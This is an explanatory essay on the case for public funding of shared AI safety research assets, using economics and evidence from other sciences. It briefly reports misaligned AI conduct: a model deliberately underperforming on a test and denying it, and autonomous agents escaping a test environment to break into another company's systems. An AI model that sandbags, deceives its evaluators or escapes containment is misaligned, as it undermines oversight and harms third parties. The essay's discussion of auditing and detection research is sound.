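# Public funding of shared infrastructure for AI safety research

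## What AI safety research needs and who holds it

Public funding of shared infrastructure for AI safety research is government spending on resources that many research teams share, such as computing power, test environments, secure access to the strongest AI systems and data that AI companies hold. It differs from the more familiar grant to one team for one project. Whether governments should do more of it depends a good deal on what this research needs and who owns those resources now.

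AI safety research looks for ways to make AI systems trustworthy, which is a different aim from making them powerful. The nearest thing the field has to an agreed list of problems is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. More than 100 people from universities, AI companies, government institutes and civil society, in 13 countries, contributed to its 2026 edition. They sort the technical work into four areas:

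- Risk assessment asks how likely and how severe a harm is, for instance by testing whether a system can carry out a cyberattack.
- Development covers what engineers do before release, from filtering the training data to attacking their own system in search of weaknesses.
- Control deals with systems already in use, and with ways of monitoring them and stepping in.
- Societal resilience concerns how everyone else prepares for failures and recovers from them. The contributors made it an area of its own in 2026, because misuse and malfunctions had grown over the year.

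The contributors also hold that investment in capabilities (what AI systems can do) continues to outpace investment in safety. They attribute this to commercial incentives. Customers pay for more capable systems, and revenues from the leading models had grown by over 400% in a year. A better method for detecting when an AI system is lying protects rivals and bystanders as well as customers, but its inventor can charge few of them for it.

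Developing one state-of-the-art model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest charitable funder in the field, gave about $409 million in 2025. The largest donor's annual giving is therefore of the same order as the cost of developing a single model. This comparison excludes what AI companies spend on safety in-house, which may be considerable.

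More research would not solve every safety problem. The Singapore Consensus acknowledges that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but that market incentives did not lead companies to use them. Public research funding, in any form, does not address that failure.

### A small project from question to result

Suppose a university team wants to know whether a language model, an AI system that produces text, hides information from its users. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason for concern, citing a documented case in which OpenAI's model o3 deliberately did badly on a test and then denied it when asked. The paper's own experiments are close to what this team would do, so they give a fair idea of what the team would need.

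The team needs people first, though not many. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which covers work on the large general-purpose models that underlie most current AI systems, puts the median project at four contributors and 123 days. Universities, AI companies, government institutes and non-profits all employ such people. They also collaborate across institutions. The secret-knowledge paper, for example, has authors from Warsaw University of Technology, Oxford and the AI company Anthropic.

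The team also needs a testbed, meaning a maintained set of tasks, a contained environment to run them in and a method of scoring. Because the team cannot rely on a model to say whether it is hiding something, the tasks must include cases where the truth is known beforehand. Cywiński and colleagues made such cases by training models to keep secrets. One model gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another obeys an encoded instruction but will not reveal it. A third gives advice that fits a user of one gender while denying that it knows the user's gender. The researchers first checked that each model really used its secret. They then judged each technique by how well a second, smaller model, acting as the auditor, could guess the secret from the evidence the technique had turned up.

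The testbed's makers published the models and code, so the hypothetical team can start from them for free. But there may be no one to keep such a testbed current after its makers move on.

The team also needs access to a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Having the weights gives researchers white-box access, which means they can inspect or alter the model's internals. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. Cywiński and colleagues worked on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B (9 billion and 70 billion weights), which Google and Meta had released for anyone to download. They chose these models partly because other researchers had already published sparse autoencoders for them. These tools break a model's internal activity into features a person can interpret.

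Compute, the processing capacity for training, running or studying models, is a modest requirement here. The secret-keeping models came from a form of retraining that needs little compute, adjusting a small set of added numbers and leaving the original weights alone. Compute is usually measured in GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four at a time, and 85% had no budget for renting more from a cloud firm. Four is also the median number of GPUs in the published papers that *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* examined. These figures don't show that four is enough, because people tend to choose questions their hardware can answer, and a count of accepted papers leaves out projects that never started for lack of compute.

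Finally, the team needs data. Cywiński and colleagues used 300 conversations to train the model with the secret word, 500 examples for the one with information about the user's gender, and 43,000 for the one with encoded instructions. They padded the two smaller sets with unrelated chat data. More capable language models wrote the examples, and any university group could generate data the same way.

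In the secret-knowledge experiments, only black-box techniques worked in every setting. The best was to write the opening words of the model's reply, such as an admission that there is a secret, and let the model continue. White-box techniques also beat the simple baselines, but by less. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with this. Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small detectors to tell lies from honest replies in four open models with between 24 and 72 billion weights, and varied how much of the model each detector could access. Moving from the text and word probabilities to the first layer of internal activity made the crucial difference. Deeper layers mattered much less, and more queries or a bigger detector helped modestly. On kinds of lie that were not in the detector's training data, extra access did not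 always help, but extra compute did.

The two findings can both be right. In the first study, the investigator could provoke responses from the model at will. In the second, the detector had to judge a reply the model had already given, and in that case the model's internals contain evidence that the text lacks. How much access a safety project needs therefore depends on the question and cannot be determined from general principles. Goyal and colleagues note that researchers must first have every level of access to measure how much an audit requires.

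### The same question about a frontier model

The invented team can now publish a respectable paper about models with planted secrets. Most people would rather know whether the systems they talk to every day hide things from them. That question is about frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, and the companies that train them (called developers here) keep most of what is needed to answer it.

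Universities no longer make the most capable AI models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, industry produced over 90% of notable models in 2025, and the most capable models are also the least transparent. For several of them, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of weights or the size of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that the leading companies also use more capable systems internally than the ones they release to the public.

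Developers give outside researchers some access to their models, on terms the developers set. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party checks on AI companies, describes this access as usually black-box, through the same interface that paying customers use. Some evaluators get access before release, but rarely for more than a few weeks. The standard interfaces can limit even black-box studies. One of the most effective techniques in the secret-knowledge experiments has the model write the user's side of the conversation, which these interfaces do not necessarily allow.

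*After the Award* (2026) draws on ten programmes that met its criteria for schemes supplying academics with models or compute. OpenAI and Anthropic run six of them. Two more come from universities, Toronto and Stanford, which hand out credits for Anthropic's Claude and for Google's cloud. The other two are a state-level alliance in Connecticut and the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a federal scheme that gives researchers compute, data and models. The list is not a complete count, but developers clearly provide a large part of what outsiders use to study developers' products.

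The limits on outside access are clearest after an accident. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from their report.

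Set side by side, the two versions of the project look like this.

| Input | Enough for the small project | What a frontier model calls for | Who holds the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | About four researchers for some months | Similar skills, plus engineers who can run risky tests safely | Developers, universities, government institutes, non-profits |
| Testbed | Published models with planted secrets | Harder tasks that the model does not recognise as a test | Scattered: developers, institutes and research groups each build their own |
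| Compute | About four GPUs | Far more, if the team runs the model itself | Developers and cloud firms; governments and universities to a lesser extent |
| Model | Weights that anyone can download | The weights or internal activity of an unreleased or closed model | The developer |
| Data | Examples that other models write | Training records and logs of real use | The developer |

A grant can buy most of what the first three rows list, but not what the last two list, because the owners do not sell it. This matters for any argument about public money because charitable funding is growing fast. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks in general in 2026, and lists a dozen other funders. That much money could pay for a great many four-person teams, but none of them would own the weights of a frontier model.

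### Paying for projects and paying for assets

Governments can support this work in two ways. They can pay for a project, in which a team proposes a question, receives money for salaries and chips, reports its findings and stops. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this through the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Governments can also pay for an asset that many projects use. NAIRR is one example. Others would be a testbed with permanent maintenance staff, or a secure facility with computing and premises built so that outsiders can study sensitive models or data without being able to take them away. Economists call these complementary assets because an idea needs them to produce anything.

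The line between a project and an asset is blurred in practice. Cywiński and colleagues' project left behind models and code that other people can use, and a grant can pay for time on someone else's asset. But nobody has to look after a project once it ends, whereas an asset needs an operator, a budget for repairs and replacement, and a rule about who may use it.

Between 2014 and 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up about 71% of the users of shared national computing resources and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*. Those universities also do much of the research, so their large share is not a problem in itself. But it suggests that opening a facility to everyone will not bring in the people who have the least, some of whom may not know how to use it.

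A grant is a better tool than a national facility for the small project on planted secrets, which needs only four GPUs for four people. The choice is less clear for the frontier version. A single team has little leverage when it asks a developer for internal access, and it cannot build a secure room for one paper. If thirty teams have questions that require such access, one room might serve them all, provided that the developer agrees to put a model in it.

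Whether an asset is worth public money that could have gone to projects depends partly on how many teams would use it and how likely a charity, a cloud firm or a developer would have been to supply it anyway. The hardest cases are those where the missing input belongs to a developer, because a government can pay for the building, the chips and the staff and still have nothing to study.

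## Complementary assets and the economic case for public funding

Economists have long studied what happens when one party has an idea and another owns the assets needed to use it. The best-known account is David Teece's *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), which by 1999 was the most cited paper ever published in *Research Policy*, according to Teece's own list of publications. It tries to explain why firms that invent something often make little money from it while imitators, customers and suppliers do well. The paper is about business strategy and trade, and applying its argument to safety research requires drawing on other economists' work.

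### Who profits from an invention

Teece's *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper, opens with the CAT scanner, which builds images of the inside of the body from X-rays. EMI, a British company that also sold records and films, developed it by the early 1970s. Godfrey Hounsfield, the EMI engineer behind it, shared a Nobel Prize in 1979, but by then EMI had lost its lead in the market, and it soon left the business. The scanner was more complicated than the equipment hospitals were used to, so they needed training, servicing and support, which competitors such as General Electric could provide and EMI largely could not.

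Teece's explanation starts with appropriability, the extent to which innovators can keep the gains from their innovations. This depends partly on the law. A patent on a new chemical may be hard to get around, but competitors can often achieve the same result as a patented process by another route. It also depends on the knowledge itself, since rivals can copy a written formula more easily than a skill that only a few engineers have. Inventors with strong protection have time to arrange whatever else they need to profit from an invention, but most have weak protection and have to worry about imitators.

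Early in an industry's life, firms compete over the basic design of the product, and an imitator who improves on the original may produce the version that becomes standard. Once a design is standard, competition shifts to price and volume, and factories and sales networks matter more.

These are examples of complementary assets, of which Teece distinguishes three kinds.

- Generic assets serve many uses and need no tailoring to the innovation. An ordinary factory that can make running shoes is one.
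- Specialised assets involve dependence in one direction. Either the innovation depends on the asset or the asset depends on the innovation.
- Co-specialised assets involve dependence in both directions. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops with unusual skills, and those shops had little other use for the skills. Container ships and container ports are another pair of this sort.

A generic asset gives its owner little bargaining power, because the inventor can go to someone else. The owner has more power when the asset is scarce and the idea is easy to copy. Suppose an idea is worth $10 million once it reaches customers, and only one distributor can reach them. If the distributor could copy the idea for $1 million, it won't pay the inventor more than that. If a patent rules out copying, neither can earn anything from the idea without the other, and they might split the $10 million evenly.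 If ten equally good distributors compete for the contract, the inventor keeps nearly all of the $10 million.

The inventor's remaining choice is whether to contract for the asset or own it. A contract saves capital, and a well-known partner can make a new product more credible. But the partner may hesitate to invest in equipment that is useless if the product fails, or may learn the technology and become a competitor. Ownership gives the inventor control and a share of the profit when success makes the asset more valuable, but it is expensive and slow. Teece recommends owning only when the asset is specialised and critical, legal protection is weak, the firm has the cash, and competitors are not already so well placed that buying in is futile. In other cases he advises a contract, or perhaps a minority stake if cash is short.

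Teece's 1986 paper discusses public policy only briefly. Teece argues that governments wanting more innovation should look beyond research and development (R&D) to complementary assets and infrastructure, and should remove barriers to building specialised and co-specialised assets. Otherwise, he argues, too much of the profit will go to imitators, who may be abroad. Removing barriers falls well short of paying for the assets, and he does not make a general case for public ownership of them.

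Teece asks who profits from an innovation, while the case for funding safety research depends on whether society gets enough of it. The answers to these questions can differ. EMI lost the market for CAT scanners, but patients still got them, and may have got them sooner because General Electric was good at selling and servicing them. Teece comes closer to the second question in a 1988 article that reuses the title *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, where he argues that R&D is often pointless for firms without access to complementary capacities. An inventor who expects to lose the gains may never start. But his argument applies to firms that want profits, and many safety researchers work at universities and charities. The case for funding them has to begin with the value of knowledge to other people.

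### Why markets supply too little knowledge

Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow developed the standard argument for public funding of research while both had ties to the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Nelson published his version in 1959 as *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research*. Basic research tends to have unforeseen uses, so the firm that pays for it captures only part of the benefit. A firm with many lines of business captures more, so it has more reason to do such research.

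Nelson took the fact that some private laboratories do basic research as evidence that society would gain from more spending on it. A profit-seeking firm keeps spending on research until the last dollar brings in just one dollar. If other people also benefit, that last dollar is worth more than a dollar to society. Nelson did not consider the argument conclusive, because research is not a uniform product and it is hard to say whether an extra unit costs the same in a public laboratory as in a private one.

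Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) gives three reasons why a free market will invest too little in research.

One is risk, since nobody can predict the output of research from its inputs. Insurance does not solve the problem, because an inventor insured against failure would have less reason to succeed. Fire insurers face a similar problem and limit the policy to the value of the goods, since an owner who stood to gain from a fire might start one. Large companies can spread the risk over many small projects, but Arrow considers this an imperfect solution.

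Another is what Arrow calls indivisibility. Once someone has produced a piece of information, passing it to one more user costs almost nothing, so the ideal price is close to zero. At that price, the producer cannot recover the cost of producing it, but any higher price excludes some people who could have used it.

The last is weak appropriability, which Teece later took as his starting point. Arrow imagines tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. Anyone who uses the metal for this property also uses the discovery, as does a second inventor who goes on to test chemically similar metals. A patent system that charged all of them the right amount would be impossibly complex. Selling the information directly creates a paradox, because buyers cannot judge what it is worth until they have it, and then they have no reason to pay.

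Even perfect royalties would not fully solve this problem. If a new process lowers costs slightly, its inventor can set a royalty equal to the whole saving. If it lowers them drastically, the product's price falls even at the most profitable royalty, so customers keep some of the gain. Arrow tentatively concludes that incentives are biased against major inventions.

He expects the shortfall to be worst in basic research, because it is used mainly as an input to further research, and its value in that use is the hardest to predict and charge for. Later work on economic growth adds a reason to care about the shortfall. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) explains that inventions often combine existing ideas, so a new idea is worth more when there are already many others to combine it with. Ten ideas make 45 possible pairs,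 and an eleventh adds ten more.

Arrow concludes that government, or some other body that does not depend on profit, has to finance research. He is much less sure how much it should spend or how it can avoid waste. On the amount, he suggests only estimating past returns and adjusting. Research contracts usually pay for costs whatever the result, which he says weakens incentives, though a contractor who performs badly may not get another contract. He also makes a point that applies directly to shared infrastructure. If researchers could rent the equipment they need, governments could contract with a much wider range of people, including individuals, because talent probably matters more than the firm around it.

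Almost half a century later, in *Reflections on “The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research”*, Nelson (2006) still agrees with most of what he wrote, but he thinks that he and Arrow relied too heavily on the idea of market failure. Universities and public laboratories have their own ways of working, and market failure is a poor explanation of why another institution does something well. Anyone proposing a public facility therefore has to show both that the market does not provide it and that it would work.

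Nelson also came to worry about patents on things that are mainly useful for doing more research, such as an antibody that picks out stem cells. A patent on a consumer product raises its price, but a patent on a research input gives its holder power over who can work in a field. Nelson reports that some holders have used this power to keep competing researchers out, which he considers harmful because technical progress depends on many people trying different approaches. The same reasoning applies to any research input with a single owner, patented or not. This connects Teece's subject to Nelson's and Arrow's, because the owner of a scarce complementary asset can take a larger share of the gains from research, and can also reduce the amount of research that gets done or steer it away from questions the owner dislikes.

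### Measurement as infrastructure

Gregory Tassey, an economist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), objected to Arrow's treatment of information as one kind of thing. He argued that technology has several components and that firms have different reasons to invest in each. In *Underinvestment in Public Good Technologies*, Tassey (2005) separates basic science, early proofs that a technology can work, the finished products that companies own, and what he calls infratechnologies. These are shared technical tools such as measurement methods, tests, reference data and the specifications that let products connect to each other.

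A telephone company buying thousands of kilometres of optical fibre needs to know how much signal the fibre loses. If every seller measures this differently, the company has to test everything itself or take the sellers' word. With an agreed test, it can compare the sellers' fibre cheaply. Tassey (2008), in *The Roles and Economic Impacts of Technology Infrastructure*, gives another example from NIST, which sells fuel samples with a precisely known sulphur content. Instrument makers, refineries, power stations and testing laboratories use them to calibrate their equipment. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, makes the general point that people can test and improve a thing once they can measure it.

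Firms normally want to keep their discoveries from competitors, so they worry about spillovers, which are benefits or harms that fall on people who neither paid for nor chose an activity. Infratechnologies such as test methods, however, are meant to be copied widely, because they are most useful when everyone adopts them. Wide copying also means that each firm would rather someone else paid for the work.

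Tassey describes these tools as quasi-public goods, which industry and government both have to supply. He argues that they are also neglected because a single test method has a modest effect, even though an industry may depend on hundreds of them, and because they are harder to see than roads and bridges. Even senior managers may not know that their company relies on them. Across 19 studies, NIST found average benefits of 44 dollars for each dollar of cost, but NIST supplies much of this infrastructure itself, and the figure should not be read as the likely return on a new project.

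A testbed for AI systems is an infratechnology in Tassey's sense because it lets different teams measure the same property in the same way and interpret each other's results. Tassey's work also gives funders a reason to examine how research spending is divided, as well as its total. Total spending may be adequate, with plenty of money for projects, but too little may go to the methods and facilities that all of them use. He argues that this imbalance is especially likely in complex new technologies, because early research often requires unusual facilities that do not exist yet, and no firm can be confident that a market will repay the cost of building them.

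### Safety as a global public good

People who argue for public spending on AI safety often call it a global public good. A good is public if one person's use does not diminish it and others cannot easily be excluded from it, as with a stable climate. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues ask how well the term fits, using a standard division of goods into four types. The following table applies this division to safety research.

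| Type of good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the owner exclude people? | Example from safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | No | No | A published method for detecting when a model is lying |
| Club | No, until it is crowded | Yes | A secure facility with free places |
| Common | Yes | No | A free computing queue that anyone may join |
| Private | Yes | Yes | An hour on a particular GPU, or of a researcher's time |

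The term "public good" fits published knowledge well. It also fits the hoped-for reduction in AI accidents, which would benefit even people in countries that contributed nothing. As Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge, it does not fit the compute, money and specialist staff that produce the knowledge. These are scarce, and those who control them can withhold them.

Some of the knowledge is also hard to classify. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety techniques can be closely tied to techniques that make AI systems more powerful, which gives governments a reason to keep them secret. A method that its inventors keep secret is at best a club good. The tie between the two kinds of technique is one form of capability spillover, the part of safety research, or of an asset bought for it, that also makes AI systems more powerful.

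A global public good is harder to fund than a national one. Nelson and Arrow wrote as if there were only one country. With many countries, a government that funds safety research is in much the same position as a firm, because most of the people who benefit live elsewhere and pay taxes to other governments. Blomquist and colleagues note that a large country may still gain enough from a public good to justify paying for it alone, even if others free-ride. They also warn that calling safety everyone's responsibility must not make the leading developers and their home governments less accountable.

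The public-good argument supports paying for safety knowledge, but it does not by itself support paying for compute or buildings. Companies already sell both, so the case for funding them also needs to explain why researchers who need them cannot simply buy them.

### An invented testbed

Suppose a testbed costs $5 million to build, plus $20,000 per team for accounts, support and security. Fifty teams would each get $150,000 of value from it. The figures are invented, but many shared assets also have a large fixed cost and a small cost per user.

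If all 50 teams take part, the testbed's total value is $7.5 million and its total cost is $6 million ($5 million plus $20,000 per team), for a net value of $1.5 million. No team would build it alone, because it would pay $5.02 million for something worth $150,000 to it.

This does not yet justify public money. A company could build the testbed for $6 million and charge each of the 50 teams the average cost of $120,000, leaving each team $30,000 ahead. At that price, the company would break even only if all 50 signed up. If it charged the full $150,000, it would need 40. Despite this risk, a private company could plausibly provide the testbed, and so could a consortium of the teams.

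Now let the teams differ, while keeping the total value at $7.5 million.

| Number of teams | Value to each | Total value | Would they pay $120,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $400,000 | $4 million | Yes |
| 15 | $150,000 | $2.25 million | Yes |
| 25 | $50,000 | $1.25 million | No |

At $120,000, half the teams don't buy access. The other 25 pay $3 million in total, but serving them costs $5.5 million. If the company raises the price to their average cost of $220,000, the middle group leaves. The ten remaining teams would have to pay $520,000 each, which is more than the testbed is worth even to them. No single price covers the cost, although the testbed would be worth $1.5 million more than it costs if every team used it.

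Losing the 25 teams that drop out first is a loss because each would get $50,000 of value from a place that costs $20,000 to provide. Their ideas may also be no worse than the other teams' ideas. The amount a team would pay depends on its budget as well as the quality of its question, and a small university group with an excellent question may have only $50,000.

If a government pays the $5 million and charges each team $20,000, all 50 join, and anyone who values a place at less than it costs stays away. Two things complicate this result. First, a private operator could also do better by charging rich teams more than poor ones. Prices of $350,000, $130,000 and $30,000 for the three groups, for example, would bring in $6.2 million. That works if the operator can tell the teams apart, which is difficult when each has a reason to claim it is poor. Second, taxes discourage some work and spending.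 If each dollar of tax cost the economy an extra 30 cents, raising $5 million would cost $1.5 million and cancel the gain exactly.

The case for public money then has to rest on the benefits to outsiders that Nelson and Arrow described. The $7.5 million is only what the testbed is worth to the teams using it, and excludes any benefit their published results bring to other researchers and the public. If that benefit were $50,000 per team, it would add $2.5 million, and the project would be worthwhile even after the cost of taxation.

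### When another grant adds little

The testbed example shows why a useful asset may not exist, but not whether an asset does more good than another grant. That depends on how easily a team can replace one input with another. A second invented example makes this precise. Let a research programme have P units of people and C units of compute, with each unit costing $100,000, and let its output be

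output = 2PC / (P + C).

Economists call this a production function with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to people, the cheapest way to produce a given output uses only about 0.5% more compute per person, so the two inputs are poor substitutes. Each of the programmes below costs $2 million.

| People | Compute | Output | Gain from one more unit of people | Gain from one more unit of compute |
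|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 6.4 | 0.08 | 1.22 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 16 | 6.4 | 1.22 | 0.08 |

In the first row, an extra unit of compute adds 16 times as much output as an extra unit of people, because new staff would mostly wait their turn for the machines. In the last row, machines stand idle because few people know how to use them, so a grant for salaries is far better than a bigger computer. Splitting the same $2 million evenly would produce about 56% more than the mix in either row. If people and compute were perfect substitutes, with output equal to half their sum, every extra unit would add 0.5 in every row, and the mix would not affect output.

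The argument for funding a shared asset holds only when something prevents teams from buying the input they lack. If the team in the first row could spend its next grant on compute, the grant would do just as much good as a public computing centre. But a funder's rules may limit grants to salaries, the asset may be too expensive for any single grant, like the $5 million testbed, or the owner may refuse to sell. If access to a closed frontier model replaces compute in the formula and the team has no access, output is zero however many people the programme employs.

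The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption, and the real value surely varies between research questions. For example, more chips would have done little for the small project on planted secrets, but extra compute sometimes improved Goyal and colleagues' lie detectors. A funder deciding between grants and assets needs to know what is limiting the projects it wants to see.

### Conditions for public funding

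Together, these arguments justify public money for a shared asset when the asset is scarce, shareable and underprovided, and when the public money does not merely displace private money.

An asset is scarce, as the term is used here, if researchers would produce noticeably more with another unit of it. High prices are weak evidence of scarcity. Long queues are better evidence, as are good projects abandoned for lack of the asset, although these are hard to count. Public funding also helps only if money can relieve the scarcity. If the supply of chips is fixed for the next year and a government gives every team a voucher for compute, cloud firms can raise their prices, and the teams may end up with little more compute than before. In Teece's terms, the owners of the scarce asset would then have taken the gains.

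An asset is shareable if serving one more team costs little compared with building it. The testbed easily qualifies, since it costs $5 million to build and $20,000 to serve each additional team. A GPU isn't shareable in this sense, because an hour that one team uses is unavailable to other teams. Pooling GPUs can still save money, since teams rarely all need them at the same time, but the saving is smaller and a commercial cloud firm can offer it too.

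Underprovision is hard to establish. Tassey warns that a gap between the social and private returns to research does not necessarily mean there is too little investment. In the testbed example, when every team valued the testbed at $150,000, outsiders might also have benefited, but a private operator could still have built it and served everyone. A government should be able to explain why nobody has supplied the asset. Public money directly addresses the problem if users cannot agree on who pays. But if a developer prefers to keep outsiders away from its model, a subsidy works only if it persuades the developer to let them in.

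The last condition concerns displacement, and Tassey considers it decisive. He argues that a public role in industrial research succeeds only if public spending complements private spending instead of replacing it, and that governments have to show this with evidence as well as theory. If a charity planned to put $3 million towards the $5 million testbed but withdraws when a government offers to pay for all of it, spending on the testbed rises by only $2 million. This may be harmless if the charity moves its money to other safety research. It is worse if the government's money replaces that of a developer that would have built and shared the testbed anyway, because the developer can then spend the savings on making its models more capable.

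## What shared research assets achieved in other fields

Economic theory can show when a shared asset deserves public money, but not how much research the asset will produce. Some evidence on how much comes from biology, satellite imaging and the chip industry. Most of it comes from cases where an existing asset suddenly became easier to use, which let economists compare the research before and after.

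These comparisons are difficult because good assets attract good research. Suppose scientists cite a paper twice as often when a national collection stocks the material it describes. The collection may have made the material easier to use, or its curators may have chosen materials that scientists already wanted. Economists therefore look for a change in access that was unrelated to the merit of the research, and compare the papers it affected with similar papers it didn't. If citations to the affected papers rise from 5 to 8 a year while citations to the others rise from 5 to 6, the estimated effect is 2 a year. This difference-in-differences estimate is correct only if citations to the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

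### Certified materials

Biologists often work on cells that another laboratory isolated years earlier. In the 1970s, Walter Nelson-Rees and his collaborators showed that a vigorous line of cells called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research. Checking cells is expensive, and most of the benefit goes to other laboratories. Biological resource centres, which test, store and distribute living materials, exist partly to do this checking. The largest, the American Type Culture Collection (ATCC), has both public and private funding.

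*Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) studied three collections of materials, mostly for cancer research, that moved to ATCC from research institutes. Two moved in the early 1980s because their host institutes were short of money, and the third began to move in 1994 after the scientist who ran it changed jobs. None moved because its contents had become popular. Furman and Stern matched each of 108 papers describing these materials with another, usually the most closely related paper in the same journal and year, and counted citations to both up to 2001.

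Apart from any effect of the move, the papers linked to ATCC received more citations than their matches, 112% more a year in one model. A simple comparison would have attributed this whole difference to ATCC. After allowing for it, Furman and Stern estimate that the move raised citations by 57% to 135%, depending on the model. Their main model gives 125%, but the estimate falls to 68% if papers linked to ATCC are allowed to age at a different rate from the others. The lower figure is safer, since important papers may continue to be cited for longer regardless of the move.

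Related papers by the same authors also gained citations, which suggests that scientists weren't merely switching from citing one paper to citing another. The extra citations came from papers that spanned several subjects, while citations from single-subject papers fell slightly. Furman and Stern take this as a sign that certification mattered, because a contaminated sample does more damage to a complex project.

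The materials were already available to other scientists before the move, and no patents covered them. The study therefore measures the value of a better custodian. Making a material available for the first time could have a quite different effect. The study also relies on only three transfers, two of them at nearly the same time, so the 108 papers provide less independent evidence than 108 separate transfers would.

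Furman and Stern also roughly compare the cost of deposits with that of research grants. They assume that adding a material to a collection costs $10,000, the top of the range in a survey, and that a citation obtained by funding new research costs $2,887, the lowest estimate they had. A paper from a leading biology department gets about 24.6 citations in its first five years. A 68% increase adds 16.7 citations, at about $600 each. For a paper from a department outside the top ten, the gain is 9.7 citations, at about $1,030 each. On these figures, a citation costs three to five times as much through grants as through deposits.

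This argument supports spending the next dollar on deposits, but only weakly supports moving most of the budget there. The $10,000 pays for one more deposit in a collection that already has staff and freezers. Someone also had to fund the research that produced the material, and a citation to an old discovery may be worth less than a new discovery.

### Cheaper access and clearer permission

The sequencing of the human genome provides a test of what happens when access to data is restricted. The Human Genome Project, a public effort to read all human DNA, put new data online within 24 hours. Celera, a private company founded in 1998, published an incomplete version of the genome in 2001 and then stopped sequencing. It controlled its data on each gene through contracts until the public project had read the same gene, which took up to two more years. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial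 research, but anyone developing a product needed a licence. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for data that they knew would be free by 2003.

Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, compared with 2.1 for the public project's genes. About 3% of the Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the public project's genes.

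Some of this gap existed before Celera's restrictions, because the public project had prioritized genes of known medical importance. When Williams adjusts for how much scientists had already published on each gene, the shortfall in publications drops from about 40% of the average to about 15%. The shortfall in diagnostic tests drops from 38% to 23%.

Williams ran two more tests to deal with this problem. The first followed the same genes over time and found that Celera's control was associated with 0.11 fewer publications per gene per year, or about 45% of the average. The second compared Celera genes that became public in 2002 with those that became public in 2003. Earlier publications do not predict which year a gene was released, so this comparison is the closest of the three to an experiment. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications per year, but scientists remained less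 likely to have linked the later genes to a human trait. The data are consistent with scientists losing a year of progress for each extra year of restriction and not making it up afterwards.

Williams summarises the overall effect as a reduction of 20% to 30%. The individual estimates vary more widely, but all of them are reductions.

Restrictions on commercial use also affected academic research. Williams suggests that academics were unsure what the contracts allowed. One scientist told Williams that she did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Many academics also hoped to commercialise their work eventually. A free facility could also lose users if its terms are unclear.

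The study has two limits. Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the loss to science as a whole was smaller. Celera may also have sped up the whole field, since the public project moved its completion date from 2005 to 2003 after the company appeared. Williams does not weigh this benefit against the harm from the restrictions. She suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum and released the data, which would have rewarded the company without keeping other researchers out.

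A study of laboratory mice provides some evidence on a separate question, whether openness discourages people from creating assets. DuPont controlled broad patents on the Oncomouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a tool for altering genes. According to Collège de France lecture slides on the study, the company demanded royalties on later discoveries, even from academics. In 1998 and 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) reached agreements with DuPont that made access cheaper for academic researchers.

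Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), in *Of Mice and Academics*, compared papers on mice that the agreements covered with papers on mice that they did not. Williams, citing an earlier draft, puts the effect at a 20% to 40% rise in citations relative to the unaffected mice. Murray and colleagues also found that researchers did not create fewer new engineered mice. That is encouraging, but a company that sells access might react differently, because academics create mice for their own research and may not need licence income. The comparison could overstate the effect on citations if the patented tools were already becoming more popular than the alternatives.

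Public bodies can also cut the price of an asset they own. Images from Landsat, NASA's long-running series of Earth-observing satellites, once cost money and came with limits on sharing. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, matched about 24,000 publications to almost 3,000 places that scientists had studied. They found that reducing the cost and the sharing restrictions substantially increased the quantity and quality of research.

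Counts of Landsat papers are much weaker evidence. The US Geological Survey made the images free in 2008, and *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications* reports exponential growth in their use, with 27,392 papers in one database by 2020. But computers and software improved during those years, so some of this growth would have happened at the old price. In the Landsat study, the price and the right to share changed together, so a government that made images free but banned sharing might see less benefit.

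### New users

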